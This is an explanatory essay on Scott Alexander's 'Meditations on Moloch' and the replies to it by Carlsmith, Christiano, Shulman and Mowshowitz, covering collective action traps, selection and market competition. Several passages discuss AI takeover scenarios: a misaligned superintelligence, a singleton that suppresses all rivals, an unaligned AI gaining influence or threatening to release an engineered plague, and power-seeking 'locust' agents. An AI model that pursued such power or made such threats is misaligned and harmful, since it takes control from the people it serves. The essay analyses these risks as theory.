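# Surplus, slack and coordination as temporary brakes on destructive competition

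## The 2014 essay and its argument

In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander argues that when people, firms or states compete hard enough, each must give up whatever does not help it win, until nothing is left to give up. Four conditions currently hold this process back, but Alexander thinks technology weakens all of them. He concludes that art, love, science and the other things people care about can last only under the rule of a machine that shares human values and is far more intelligent than any human.

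Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He published the essay on 30 July 2014 on Slate Star Codex, a blog he had started the year before. The blog became a main venue of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who try to reason well, many of whom worry about the dangers of AI. He now writes on its successor, Astral Codex Ten, and still writes about those dangers. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he argues with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is so dangerous.

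The Moloch of the title is a god in the Hebrew Bible whose worshippers sacrificed children to him. *Moloch's bargain*, an October 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces the essay's use of the name to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where it occurs 39 times in the second part, and Ginsberg's use to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. Ginsberg asks what has crushed people's minds and imaginations, and answers "Moloch". Alexander takes this as a reply to an older puzzle: if everybody hates the way things are, who keeps them that way? In his view, nobody does. Moloch stands for the pull of incentives on people who would all prefer something else. Alexander gives the system a god's name because picturing it as a person makes it plain how little it resembles one. He also draws on the child sacrifice near the end, where the god promises power to anyone who will burn whatever they hold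 dearest.

His first example is a deliberately absurd imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. The country needs no dictator, and its leaders may hate the rules as much as anyone else. A citizen who stops alone is killed, and so is anyone who spares that citizen, but they could all stop together if they had some way of agreeing to it.

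### The prisoner's dilemma and the multipolar trap

The standard model of such predicaments is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. Police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same terms. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge.

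The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form in terms of four payoffs. If one player confesses while the other stays silent, the confessor gets T, the temptation, and the silent player gets S, the "sucker" payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, if both stay silent, and P, the punishment, if both confess. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Confessing is better whatever the other player does, because it yields T rather than R if the other stays silent, and P rather than S if the other confesses. Two self-interested players therefore both confess and get P, although both would have preferred R. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A player who switched to silence alone would drop from P to S.

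A multipolar trap is a situation in which many competitors each gain by sacrificing something they value, and all end up worse off. In international relations, a "multipolar" world is one with more than two centres of power. The EA Forum (2021) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a looser use that requires only more than one. Second Renaissance's glossary entry *Multipolar trap* gives Alexander's essay as the likely source of the phrase "multipolar trap" and treats the term as a new label for what others call a collective action problem.

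An example from LessWrong, the rationalists' discussion site, involves scientists competing for grants. Each must spend more and more time on applications to keep up with colleagues who are doing the same. They end up with no more money than before and less time for research, but a scientist who drops out soon loses the position to someone who keeps competing. The shock country is easier to escape in one respect, because once everybody had stopped, nobody would gain by starting again. If the scientists all promised to cap their hours on applications, each would still gain by breaking the promise, just as a prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma gains by confessing even when sure the other will stay silent.

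### The island of rats

Alexander describes fourteen cases and repeatedly returns to the fourth, in which a few rats land on an unspoiled island full of edible plants. They live well, lounge about and make art. Each has a dozen children, who each have a dozen more, and within a couple of generations the island holds ten thousand rats, which is as many as it can feed. From then on, some of every generation must die. One sect abandons art to look for food, and its members die at a slightly lower rate than the other rats. After enough generations, no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

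The crowded island is in a Malthusian condition, in which population has grown until the average member lives at subsistence. The term refers to Thomas Malthus, who published his theory of population in 1798. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, state that in human societies before industry, better technology raised income per person only temporarily. They write that population growth counterbalanced the expansion of resources, leaving a larger population that was not significantly richer.

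Selection removes the art. It occurs when some types spread at the expense of others because they survive better, reproduce faster or attract more copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports three conditions for selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ from one another, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in how well they do so. The rats meet all three conditions, because some make art and some forage, the foragers die less often, and their young grow up to be foragers.

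Art is the first of several things the rats lose. A sect that limits couples to two offspring to reduce crowding is outnumbered by its rivals and disappears. A sect that benefits from cannibalism spreads until every rat is a cannibal. If some rats eat less because the island's nuts are running out, greedier rats eat what they leave, and most of the population starves before the cycle starts again. Alexander adds that real evolution is not quite this harsh, and he presents the island as the pure case, in which the mechanism is easiest to see.

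Alexander finds the same mechanism in most of his other examples. The first ten include the prisoner's dilemma itself, an auction whose rules lead people to pay ten dollars for a one-dollar bill, fish farmers who pollute the lake they share, garment makers who would pay better wages if their rivals were certain to do the same, and parents who take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools. They also include farming's displacement of hunting and gathering, arms races, and cancer. In the tenth, governments cut taxes and regulations to lure businesses from one another. This is usually called a "race to the bottom", and Alexander extends the name to all the cases. In each, competitors sacrifice one value after another for advantage until they have nothing left to trade away. Each advantage lasts only until the others copy it, which returns everyone to the same relative position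 but leaves them all worse off in absolute terms.

In examples 11 to 14, by contrast, some outside force, usually social stigma, keeps competition weak enough that nobody sinks to subsistence, but resources are wasted every year and no one inside the system can stop it. Employers hire by the name of the college, so students go to college whether or not they learn anything there. If only one scientific journal began printing negative results, it would look duller than its competitors. Officials keep subsidizing corporations for fear of losing their support. The last example is the United States Congress. In the polls Alexander cites, 9% of Americans liked Congress at the time, while 62% of those who could name their own representative approved of that person. These cases show how a system can stay bad even when everyone knows of something better, but the prediction that competition will destroy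 all human values rests on the first ten examples.

### Four brakes

Alexander then explains why most people do not live like the rats. He compares incentives to the slope of the land and institutions to a river, whose course anyone can predict from the terrain. Each time competitors trade away a value, the river flows further downhill, toward a sea where nothing of value remains. He names four reasons why the river has not reached the sea. Each is a brake, a condition that stops or slows a race to the bottom.

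The first brake is excess resources. A population with more than it needs to survive and reproduce at its present size can spend some of the surplus on art without losing out to rivals who do not. The second is physical limits, which make cruelty unprofitable past a certain point. A slave-owner who denies his slaves food and sleep, for example, soon gets less work from them. The third is utility maximization, meaning that firms and politicians win partly by satisfying customers, workers and voters. The last is coordination, which is agreement among competitors with some means of enforcing it, such as a state's laws and police.

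The name of the third, "utility maximization," can mislead because in economics it ordinarily describes a person choosing the option he or she likes best. Alexander uses it for contests in which winning depends partly on pleasing people. A rat on the island gains nothing by pleasing other rats, but a company that displeases its customers loses sales and a party that displeases voters loses office. The effort to win such contests does people some good for as long as pleasing them helps competitors win.

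Alexander calls the first three "bad reasons" and coordination the one good reason. He does not explain the difference, but most likely he means that the first three protect human values only by accident, so a change of circumstances could end that protection. People coordinate on purpose, to get out of a trap. He has only limited trust in coordination too, because governments, guilds and churches consist of people who compete for jobs and status, and so fall into traps of their own.

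### The argument step by step

The reasoning runs through eight parts, with digressions on Las Vegas and the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft, and Alexander never numbers its steps. In order, they are these:

1. Intense competition eliminates any value that competitors can trade for advantage.
2. Four brakes now prevent this: excess resources, physical limits, utility maximization and coordination.
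3. Technology weakens each of the four.
4. No other brake will replace them.
5. So human values survive only under a single power that shares them.

Alexander uses the rats and the other examples to support the first step, and the second step to answer the objection that the world does not look like the island. He begins the third by arguing that a trap requires an opportunity to trade some value for an advantage, and that new technology creates such opportunities. For example, no country could enter a nuclear arms race before nuclear weapons existed.

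He then considers how technology could affect each brake. Drugs can extend the body's limits, and robots don't need sleep. Minds that run as software could copy themselves in moments and use up any surplus. Once robots work better and more cheaply than people, firms have no reason to please workers and little reason to please customers without wages. Better propaganda makes winning votes depend less on governing well. Coordination is the only brake he thinks technology could also strengthen, since the internet lets people find each other and organize. But he thinks coordination fails unless those who agree command most of the available force, which they would not against a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability. He therefore regards the present as a rare and temporary period of safety, which he calls the "dream time", a term from the economist Robin Hanson.

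Alexander offers no general proof of the fourth step, but he rejects the substitutes that occur to him. He supposes that an absolute monarch competes with no one and could halt every race inside the country, but then everything depends on the whims of one person, who may turn out to be a Stalin. Another proposal, which he takes from the blogger Warg Franklin, is for one society to wall itself off, subordinate its markets to human interests and shut out harmful ideas. But armies, diseases, ideas and cheaper goods from outside press on it constantly, and the society must succumb, join the race, or spend more and more of its wealth on keeping them out.

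### Two endings and the Gardener

Alexander expects destructive competition to end in one of two ways if nothing diverts it. The first is the outcome the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky fears, in which people build a superintelligence but fail to give it the right goal. It pursues an arbitrary goal instead, such as making paper clips in the stock example, and uses everything else in the universe, including people, as raw material.

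In the second ending, many winners go on competing. Hanson has described a future economy of emulated humans, software copies of human minds that can duplicate themselves at will. Alexander supposes that they could also edit their own code, and that under enough pressure they would delete even the desire for love or art if it slowed them down. He acknowledges that Hanson does not consider this future a nightmare, and says that Hanson is wrong. Following Bostrom, Alexander adds that if consciousness puts minds at a disadvantage, competition will remove that too, leaving an economy that goes on working and building with nobody there to experience it.

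Alexander's way out is a garden, which he calls the opposite of a trap, a place where one gardener decides what grows. His Gardener would be a superintelligence that governs the whole universe and optimizes it for human values. He thinks this is possible because of an argument in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better one still, and this cycle may run so fast that the first machine to enter it leaves every rival behind and can suppress competition permanently. Bostrom calls such a machine a singleton. Alexander would expect disaster if several machines entered the cycle together. The Gardener and the maker of paper clips would come to power in the same way, and neither would have a competitor left to restrain it, so the outcome would depend on the machine's values when it wins.

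## Two ways competition can destroy what people value

The first step of Alexander's argument is that competition can strip away values, which can happen in two ways. It can drive competitors to an outcome none of them wants, as when the fish farmers in his third example pollute a lake they would all rather keep clean. It can also replace those who hold a value, as when foraging rats replace the island's art-making rats, and the foragers' descendants may never miss the art. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk that the essay does not distinguish well enough between these cases, and that they need different remedies.

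The farmers suffer a shared loss, in which everyone ends up worse off by their own standards and so would accept a deal to stop. The artistic rats' case may be better described as displacement, in which those who hold a value lose ground to rivals who do not hold it and want no deal. Alexander's summary of his examples includes both. He writes that those who refuse to make the sacrifice die out, which is displacement, and that in the end everyone is worse off than before, which is a shared loss.

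### A loss that every competitor shares

The lake example comes from an older piece Alexander wrote against libertarianism, which he later reposted as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand companies each own one fish farm on the lake, and in clean water each farm earns $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm, its own included, by $1 a month. If all thousand farms pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

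If n farms run without a filter, a farm with one earns 700 − n dollars and a farm without one earns 1,000 − n.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 a month and loses $1 to the extra waste, a gain of $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so each filter switched off leaves the lake's farms $700 a month poorer in total. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. The temptation T is $999 for a farmer who stops filtering while everyone else continues, the reward R is $700 each when everyone filters, and the punishment P is $0 when nobody does. The sucker's payoff S is a loss of $299 for a farmer who keeps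 filtering after everyone else has stopped.

The first farmers to switch off their filters earn more than the $700 they would get if everybody filtered. Once more than 300 have done so, even the polluters would be better off if everybody filtered. In Alexander's telling, a farmer named Steve switches off his filter first, sees his profit fall to $600 once 400 farms have followed him, and asks the others to join a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999 while the signers earn $699, and the signers start to drop out too. Each farmer has some reason to want a pact, but often a stronger reason to be the one who stays outside it. Dividing the lake into private plots does not help, because waste drifts across the boundaries.

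In *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, Steve solves the problem by declaring himself King of the Lake and threatening anyone who doesn't filter. While the other farmers keep the pact, Mike would oppose a king, who would cut his profit from $999 to $700. Once the pact has collapsed and everyone earns nothing, he has as much to gain from a king as anyone else. Farmers who expect to deal with each other for years might manage without one.

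Carlsmith puts arms races in the same class, because both sides would rather keep smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else. He also includes a race to settle space in which each side burns up resources just to get ahead of the other. He is fairly hopeful about such cases because no one wants the waste, though agreement may be hard to reach and harder to enforce.

### Displacement and its arithmetic

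A shared loss can turn into displacement. Once 700 farms have dropped their filters, a farmer who filters on principle earns nothing, and loses money every month if more farms follow. That farmer eventually sells the farm, perhaps to somebody without the principle. A deal could still bring the filters back to the lake, because the polluters also want clean water. But the foragers left on the island have no taste for art, so they would gain nothing from a pact to revive it and may not see any loss to fix.

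In an earlier essay discussing Alexander's piece, Carlsmith points out that how strong this worry is depends on facts the argument leaves open, including how uncompetitive the various kinds of goodness are.

A simple model shows how much depends on that. Suppose that keeping a value costs its holders a fraction s of their growth in each generation. If everyone else leaves w descendants on average, the holders leave w(1 − s). Dividing the number of holders by the number of non-holders cancels w, so each generation multiplies the odds of the holders against the rest by (1 − s), whether the whole population is growing or shrinking. After t generations,

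odds = starting odds × (1 − s)^t

If holders of a trait leave 1% fewer offspring than the rest, a population that starts evenly split will have 1 holder in 100 after about 457 generations. If they leave 10% fewer, it takes about 44. At 25 years per human generation, that is roughly 11,000 years and 1,100 years. Software that copied itself once a day would go through 457 generations in fifteen months. The formula never reaches zero, but a real population can lose its last holder. On an island of ten thousand rats, if artists leave 1% fewer offspring, only one artist remains after about 916 generations, and a single accident could then end the art.

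The result is quite sensitive to the model's assumptions that offspring always share their parents' values, that the disadvantage of holding a value stays constant and that the value brings no competitive benefit. If art puts artists at a 1% disadvantage but one in a thousand of the foragers' young takes it up anyway, the decline stops when artists are a tenth of the population, because converts then make up for the losses. (In general, the holders' share settles at the conversion rate divided by the disadvantage, s, if the conversion rate is the smaller of the two.) If the disadvantage instead starts at 10% and halves every generation, the holders' share falls from 50% to about 45% and stays there. A value that helps its holders compete, for instance by making them trust each other, may leave them at no net disadvantage.

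A small disadvantage is fatal only if it persists. The model also doesn't specify where the disadvantage comes from, and those who hold a value may have some choice about that. A rat that loves art but forages all day leaves as many young as any other forager. The disadvantage comes from spending time making art, not from loving it.

### Copying the winner's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, applies this idea to a world with powerful AI. Christiano supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue the goals people intend, controls 1% of the world's resources and that people control the other 99%. An argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor suggests that people can then expect to decide what happens to about 99% of the universe. If people are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each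 group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each group should end up with the same share as the AI.

The argument relies on the strategy-stealing assumption that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. This influence must be flexible, because people do not yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later how to use it. The name comes from the mathematics of games. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

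Many strategies look easy to copy. If an unaligned AI makes money in some business, an aligned AI can run the same business and send the profits to a different bank account. In the selection model, s would then be zero, and good values would keep their initial share. But copying works better for a majority than for a minority. If someone gains by working with people who share their values, others can use the same strategy only if their own values are at least as common.

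Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and concludes that it is not really true but is close enough to act on. His chief worry is that people may not know how to build aligned AI. "Build a very capable AI" would then be a good plan only for someone whose goals happened to match the AI's. He also considers impatience. If an AI with 1% of all resources spends everything on influencing the future while people spend a tenth of what they have, the AI puts in 1 unit against their 9.9, and its share rises from 1% to about 9%. He regards this as a single jump rather than a steady drain. In the model, it would be a worse starting point with s still at zero.

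Threats are harder to deal with. A faction with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and those who hold the other 99% cannot copy that strategy. Even players with exactly the same moves can fare very differently if one of them minds disaster less. In one such game, a moderate values winning at 3, a win for the fanatic at 2 and disaster at 0, while the fanatic values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. The moderate goes first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If the moderate passes, the fanatic has the same three options. If both pass, they toss a coin to decide the winner.

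The fanatic would press the button, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and the coin toss is worth only 1.5. The moderate expects this, so passing is worth 1.2 to the moderate, pressing first is worth 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. The moderate therefore surrenders at once, even though every move open to the fanatic was open to the moderate first. Taylor's symmetry argument does not cover this game because it applies only where one side's gain is always the other's loss, and here the moderate loses something in a disaster that the fanatic does not.

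Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, raised a different difficulty. People cannot copy a strategy they do not understand, and a clever AI's strategies may be too complex or subtle for them. Christiano in effect answers that users need not understand the strategy, because they can ask an aligned AI to gather influence and keep it under their control, and the AI works out how. That seems right as far as it goes, but it depends entirely on the AI being aligned, and misalignment is the failure Christiano worries about most.

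### Locusts and other rivals

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. His main example is an agent he calls a locust, which values growing and consuming resources as fast as possible and has no further use for them. An AI that makes paper clips is less of a problem in this one respect, because it wants to turn galaxies into paper clips. If a race to settle space burned up the galaxies, this AI would lose along with everyone else, so it would have a reason to agree to a slower race.

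A locust would not agree, because it values the waste that other competitors would make sacrifices to avoid. This is displacement in its purest form. A locust might reach a new galaxy and burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to live in that galaxy could match the locust's speed only by destroying the galaxy themselves. Similarly, a locust that liked weapons for their own sake would not accept a treaty to limit them.

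Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he gets to pick the rival. It would be surprising if no possible set of values had any advantage over good ones, so the practical question is whether anything like a locust will come into existence. He suspects there is at least some pressure in that direction. Agents that start to value power for its own sake, rather than for what they can do with it, may gain an advantage over those that don't, and selection would then favour them.

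Christiano's other examples include agents that will not lie, cheat or steal, and so have fewer strategies to choose from than a rival without such scruples. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, so a good agent could copy it only by doing the harm it wants to prevent. If good agents must protect human beings, who are frail, an enemy can threaten those humans. Christiano gives the example of an AI that threatens to release an engineered plague. An AI that cares only about paper clips has no one to protect, although it does rely on machinery that an enemy could attack.

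Caution can be a handicap too. An agent that wants its successors to share its values must check each one before releasing it, while an agent that doesn't care can copy and modify itself freely. Some colonies that broke away from their parent countries became very influential, and a country that insisted on perfect loyalty might never have founded them.

When a rival does not want a deal, agreement among the others is useful mainly for stopping that rival. Carlsmith's remedy is to keep such agents from arising or growing strong, for instance by banning their creation or by limiting reproduction, military power or the settlement of space. He finds this frightening because an authority able to enforce such limits could become a tyranny or halt all growth and learning. Christiano makes a milder version of the same point, saying that a majority need not copy a minority because it can stop the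 minority from doing something bad. This works only while the good agents are the majority.

### Competing first and spending later

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, argued in 2012 that locusts would gain almost nothing from their single-mindedness. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that start to settle an otherwise empty universe at the same time. One consists of locusts. The other, which he calls the Eudaimonians, wants to fill the universe with people leading rich and happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians should first spread as fast as they can, and begin to use resources for good lives only once they reach the most distant galaxies within range.

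The only disadvantage of good values is then the extra information the colonizers must carry. Shulman expects both sides to send out self-replicating probes, which must already store vast amounts of information about navigation and technology. An instruction to turn to welfare at the end might add one part in a billion to the data, which make up a small part of a probe's mass. He guesses that the instruction would slow the probes by perhaps a trillionth. By the time the locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, and chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

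Even a trillionth would be fatal in an endless race, just as any constant s is fatal in the selection model. But because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years can be reached, so the race has to end. Shulman adds that computers can correct errors by comparing copies of their data, which makes a probe much less likely than an animal to pass on altered goals. The Eudaimonians would have to burn some resources for speed early on, but they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached.

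Robin Hanson replied that the plan could work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This is a fair distinction, but someone would still have to write the program before the race begins.

A more serious doubt is whether the Eudaimonians could keep what they had won. If a small force can defend a galaxy, they can spend most of it on good lives. If attackers have the advantage, the Eudaimonians must keep arming as long as locusts remain, and can never stop competing. Shulman thinks the great distances between stars favour the defender. Carlsmith has heard many people say this confidently but does not share their confidence. The rats are worse off than either civilization because their island is already full and their competition for food never ends, so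 a rat that put off making art until the competition was over would never make any.

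## How strong competition is in markets and in nature

Alexander's argument depends on competition so intense that even a small sacrifice determines who survives. The rats on the island face such competition by construction, but firms, animals and people may not. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the essay's fourteen examples and points out that the world seldom looks like them. Many families spend reasonable amounts on housing. Most countries hold military spending to a modest share of the economy, and hardly anyone runs auctions that sell one dollar for ten dollars. Foragers never completely died out, and even people in Malthusian conditions have usually had some life outside work.

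### Perfect competition and the value that remains

Mowshowitz's explanation starts from perfect competition, an idealized market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information, free entry and exit, no transport costs and no restrictions on trade. A seller who charges more than the others loses every customer, so the price falls to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. A firm that spent money on anything its customers did not pay for would lose money.

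In *Perfect Competition*, the next post in his series, Mowshowitz grants that perfect competition would destroy all value except whatever the competitors compete on. He argues that since value remains, competition must be imperfect. The inference is valid, but it shows little about how imperfect competition is or how long it will stay that way. Value could also remain because of Alexander's four brakes, a list Mowshowitz considers incomplete.

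*Imperfect Competition* (2019) uses everyday shopping as evidence for a further brake on competition. It reports identical packages of Kerrygold butter at $3.19, $3.79 and about $4.49 in three supermarkets within a few blocks of one another. The most expensive shop charges 41% more than the cheapest and keeps its customers because people want to buy everything in one trip and don't know every price. Farmers' markets are even further from perfect competition. Cider varies from batch to batch, shoppers grow loyal to a particular stall, and a farmer who likes plum tomatoes will grow them even if another crop would pay better.

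Some markets are harsher than perfect competition. Mowshowitz calls competition "super-perfect" when producers cannot leave freely, so too many stay and they cannot even break even. His examples are internet ride-hailing and, at some times in the past, airlines. But he doubts that extreme competition can last, because people with nothing to spare stop raising children, maintaining infrastructure and defending norms. Eventually some new shock brings the order down and the cycle starts again.

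Several readers objected that Mowshowitz had conceded too much to Alexander. Perfect competition removes economic profit, which is what a business earns beyond what its owner could have earned elsewhere. A baker who clears $60,000 a year and could earn the same in another job makes no economic profit, but still has $60,000 to live on and can spend some of it on art. Wages sink to subsistence only if workers are extremely abundant. The old "iron law of wages", under which pay always returns to subsistence, depends on people having more children whenever they have more money, but for about two centuries rising incomes have generally gone with smaller families.

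Mowshowitz answered that he meant a whole world of perfect competition, in which labour could never be scarce. This assumes the conclusion, and the readers seem to be right. The rats live at subsistence because of their birth rate, and a perfectly competitive market without such a birth rate could leave everyone comfortable.

Brendan Long, commenting on *Imperfect Competition*, argued that Alexander's garment makers suffer from a lack of competition, because barriers keep them from leaving for a better trade. Even if they owned the sweatshop, he said, they could not raise their own pay without losing customers to cheaper rivals. Long added that people escaped the poverty of the early industrial revolution by producing more, not by competing less. Mowshowitz replied that changing jobs or industries is not free, which was why he had introduced the idea of super-perfect competition. He had argued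 earlier in the exchange that inefficient markets can allow kinds of value that efficient ones would eliminate.

### Which firms survive

The market selection hypothesis, which economists have long debated, is close to Alexander's first step. It holds that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximized profit. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) associates it above all with Milton Friedman, who defended it in 1953. Friedman argued that a firm that finds the best course for any reason, not necessarily by calculation, prospers and gains the means to expand, while one that doesn't loses resources and can continue only if somebody supplies more from outside.

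The economist Armen Alchian had already proposed a weaker version in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). A firm survives if it makes some profit, and for that it only has to be better than its actual rivals, however poor they are. A firm may also survive by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are first level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, so a firm's long history does not prove that it was run well. On Alchian's account, a costly practice can last as long as no rival does without it. This is only slightly reassuring, because Alexander's races begin when one competitor drops the practice.

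In Dutta and Radner's model, the firms that maximize profit are the ones that fail. Each firm holds a cash reserve, earns a random amount each period and goes bankrupt if the reserve runs out. Profit means the expected total that the owner withdraws, with later withdrawals discounted at the interest rate. Each extra dollar in the reserve makes the firm safer, but by less than the dollar before it, so above some level the owner gains more by withdrawing the dollar. A profit maximizer therefore never lets the reserve grow past that level, and sooner or later a long enough run of losses uses it up.

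An owner who pays out less can escape this. In the simplest case, earnings average m a year with variance s, the owner pays out a constant amount w that is smaller than m, and the firm starts with a reserve of y. Then

probability of never failing = 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

For a firm whose earnings average $10 million a year with a standard deviation of $20 million, s is 400. If the firm pays out $5 million a year, its chance of lasting forever is 63% if it starts with $40 million and 86% if it starts with $80 million.

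An owner who leaves some earnings in the reserve can still attract investors if some firms can earn more than others, because the better firms can pay the market rate of return and have money left over. New firms arrive in every period, some that maximize profit and some that don't. All the maximizers eventually fail, while some of the others never do, so in the very long run almost no surviving firm maximizes profit.

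Dutta and Radner's model shows that a market need not eliminate every firm that puts something ahead of profit. But the survivors in the model gave up profit for safety, which itself helps them compete, so the result offers less hope for firms that give it up for art or kindness. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* describes an uglier departure from profit, in which a firm with market power outlasts its rivals by harming itself a little and them more. Dutta and Radner's model also leaves out firms taking customers from one another. Their preliminary work on that kind of rivalry suggests that it neither guarantees nor rules out the survival of profit maximizers.

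### How far apart rivals are

Real markets are not as tight as the island. If they were, firms making the same thing would be about equally efficient, but their efficiency varies widely. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) makes 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. Syverson also cites Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2009), who found average ratios above 5 in China and India.

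Newer figures show no sign that competition is closing the gap. *A Joint Project* (2024), by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau, covers 86 manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. In the average industry, plants at the 75th percentile produced about 2.3 times as much per hour of work as plants at the 25th in 1987, and about 2.6 times as much in 2021. The ratio for total factor productivity rose from about 1.6 to 1.7.

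Researchers usually have to infer output from revenue. As Syverson notes, this tends to understate how much plants differ in physical efficiency, because more efficient plants tend to charge lower prices. Differences among workers explain part of the productivity gap. Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, adjusted for experience, schooling, pay and other worker characteristics in eight Danish industries. The ratio of productivity at the 90th percentile to that at the 10th fell from 3.27 to 2.68, so most of the gap remained.

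More productive firms are more likely to survive, a finding Syverson describes as robust in almost any country, period or industry. But this selection leaves the leaders a good deal of room. A plant that makes 1.92 times as much as a rival still in business could spend a tenth of its output on better conditions for its workers and still be ahead by a factor of 1.73. Laggards also have some time to recover, because on average a plant carries over only 60 to 80% of its lead or lag from one year to the next. The real danger is to firms that stay near the bottom, and to any value found mainly among them.

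### Chance and rarity in nature

Selection also has limits in nature, and one of them is luck. Some animals leave more young than others by chance, so traits can become more common or rarer even when they make no difference to survival. Biologists call this drift and measure its strength by the effective population size, Ne. This is the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one if every adult were equally likely to leave young. Ne is usually smaller than the actual number of animals, because a few animals do much of the breeding or because numbers sometimes crash.

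Drift alone carries one of two variants to 100% in something like 2Ne generations, after which selection has nothing left to act on. A trait that costs its bearers a fraction s of their offspring builds up a total disadvantage of about 2Ne × s in that time. If s is well below 1/(2Ne), this total is well below 1, and luck decides the outcome. A formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1962 gives the odds. Writing x for 2Ne × s, a slightly harmful new mutation takes over the population x/(e^x − 1) times as often as a harmless one. (Here s is the cost to an animal with two copies of the mutation, and one copy costs half as much.)

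Geneticists often put the long-run Ne of human beings at about 10,000, which makes the threshold 1 in 20,000. A mutation that reduces fitness by exactly that much spreads to the whole population 58% as often as a harmless one. If the reduction is a tenth as large, the figure is 95%, and if it is ten times as large, the figure is 0.05%.

In a population of ten thousand rats, drift outweighs selection against making art only if art reduces a rat's litter by less than about 1 in 20,000. If litter size grew in proportion to the time spent foraging in a sixteen-hour day, that would allow each rat about three seconds of art a day. A 1% reduction would be small enough only in a population of fewer than fifty. Drift doesn't favour art either, since it can remove a neutral trait as easily as spread it.

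Frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is, protects variety much better. Suppose that the island's nuts can feed 6,000 rats and its roots 4,000, and that each rat can eat only one or the other. While root-eaters are rare, each has plenty of food, so they multiply until they make up 40% of the population. If they digest their food 10% less well, the roots feed only 3,600 rats and the root-eaters settle at 37.5%, whereas a permanent 10% handicap would wipe them out in the simple selection model. Rats of both kinds still starve in every generation, so this protection needs no surplus.

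Certain fish in Lake Tanganyika live by biting scales off other fish. Some have mouths that bend left and others have mouths that bend right, and each kind attacks one flank of its prey. The biologist Michio Hori reported in 1993 that the prey guard the flank that the more common kind attacks. The rarer kind then eats better, which keeps the two kinds near equal numbers.

Restraint in fighting can survive in the same way. In the hawk–dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith made famous, hawks always fight over food, while doves share with each other and retreat from hawks. If a meal is worth 2 and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth 5, hawks settle at two-fifths of the population, because when they are common they mostly injure one another. But if hunger raises the value of the meal to 5 or more, hawks take over the whole population. Art on the island has less protection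 than the doves, because a rat that makes art gives up the same amount of foraging however few artists there are.

### A fifth brake

Alexander could accept nearly all of this and reply that it only delays the outcome. By the selection arithmetic, even a small disadvantage is eventually fatal if it never lets up. *Moloch Hasn't Won* states the essay's long-run case fairly. Once technology stops changing and competitors have used up the surplus, the differences that shelter them from one another fade. Those who pursue a single goal also get better at it, and take resources from everything they are indifferent to. In *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz concedes that in a static and highly advanced world, the shocks that now break up bad systems might cease, which would make the danger much greater. He sets this aside as a different problem, though it is the main problem for Alexander.

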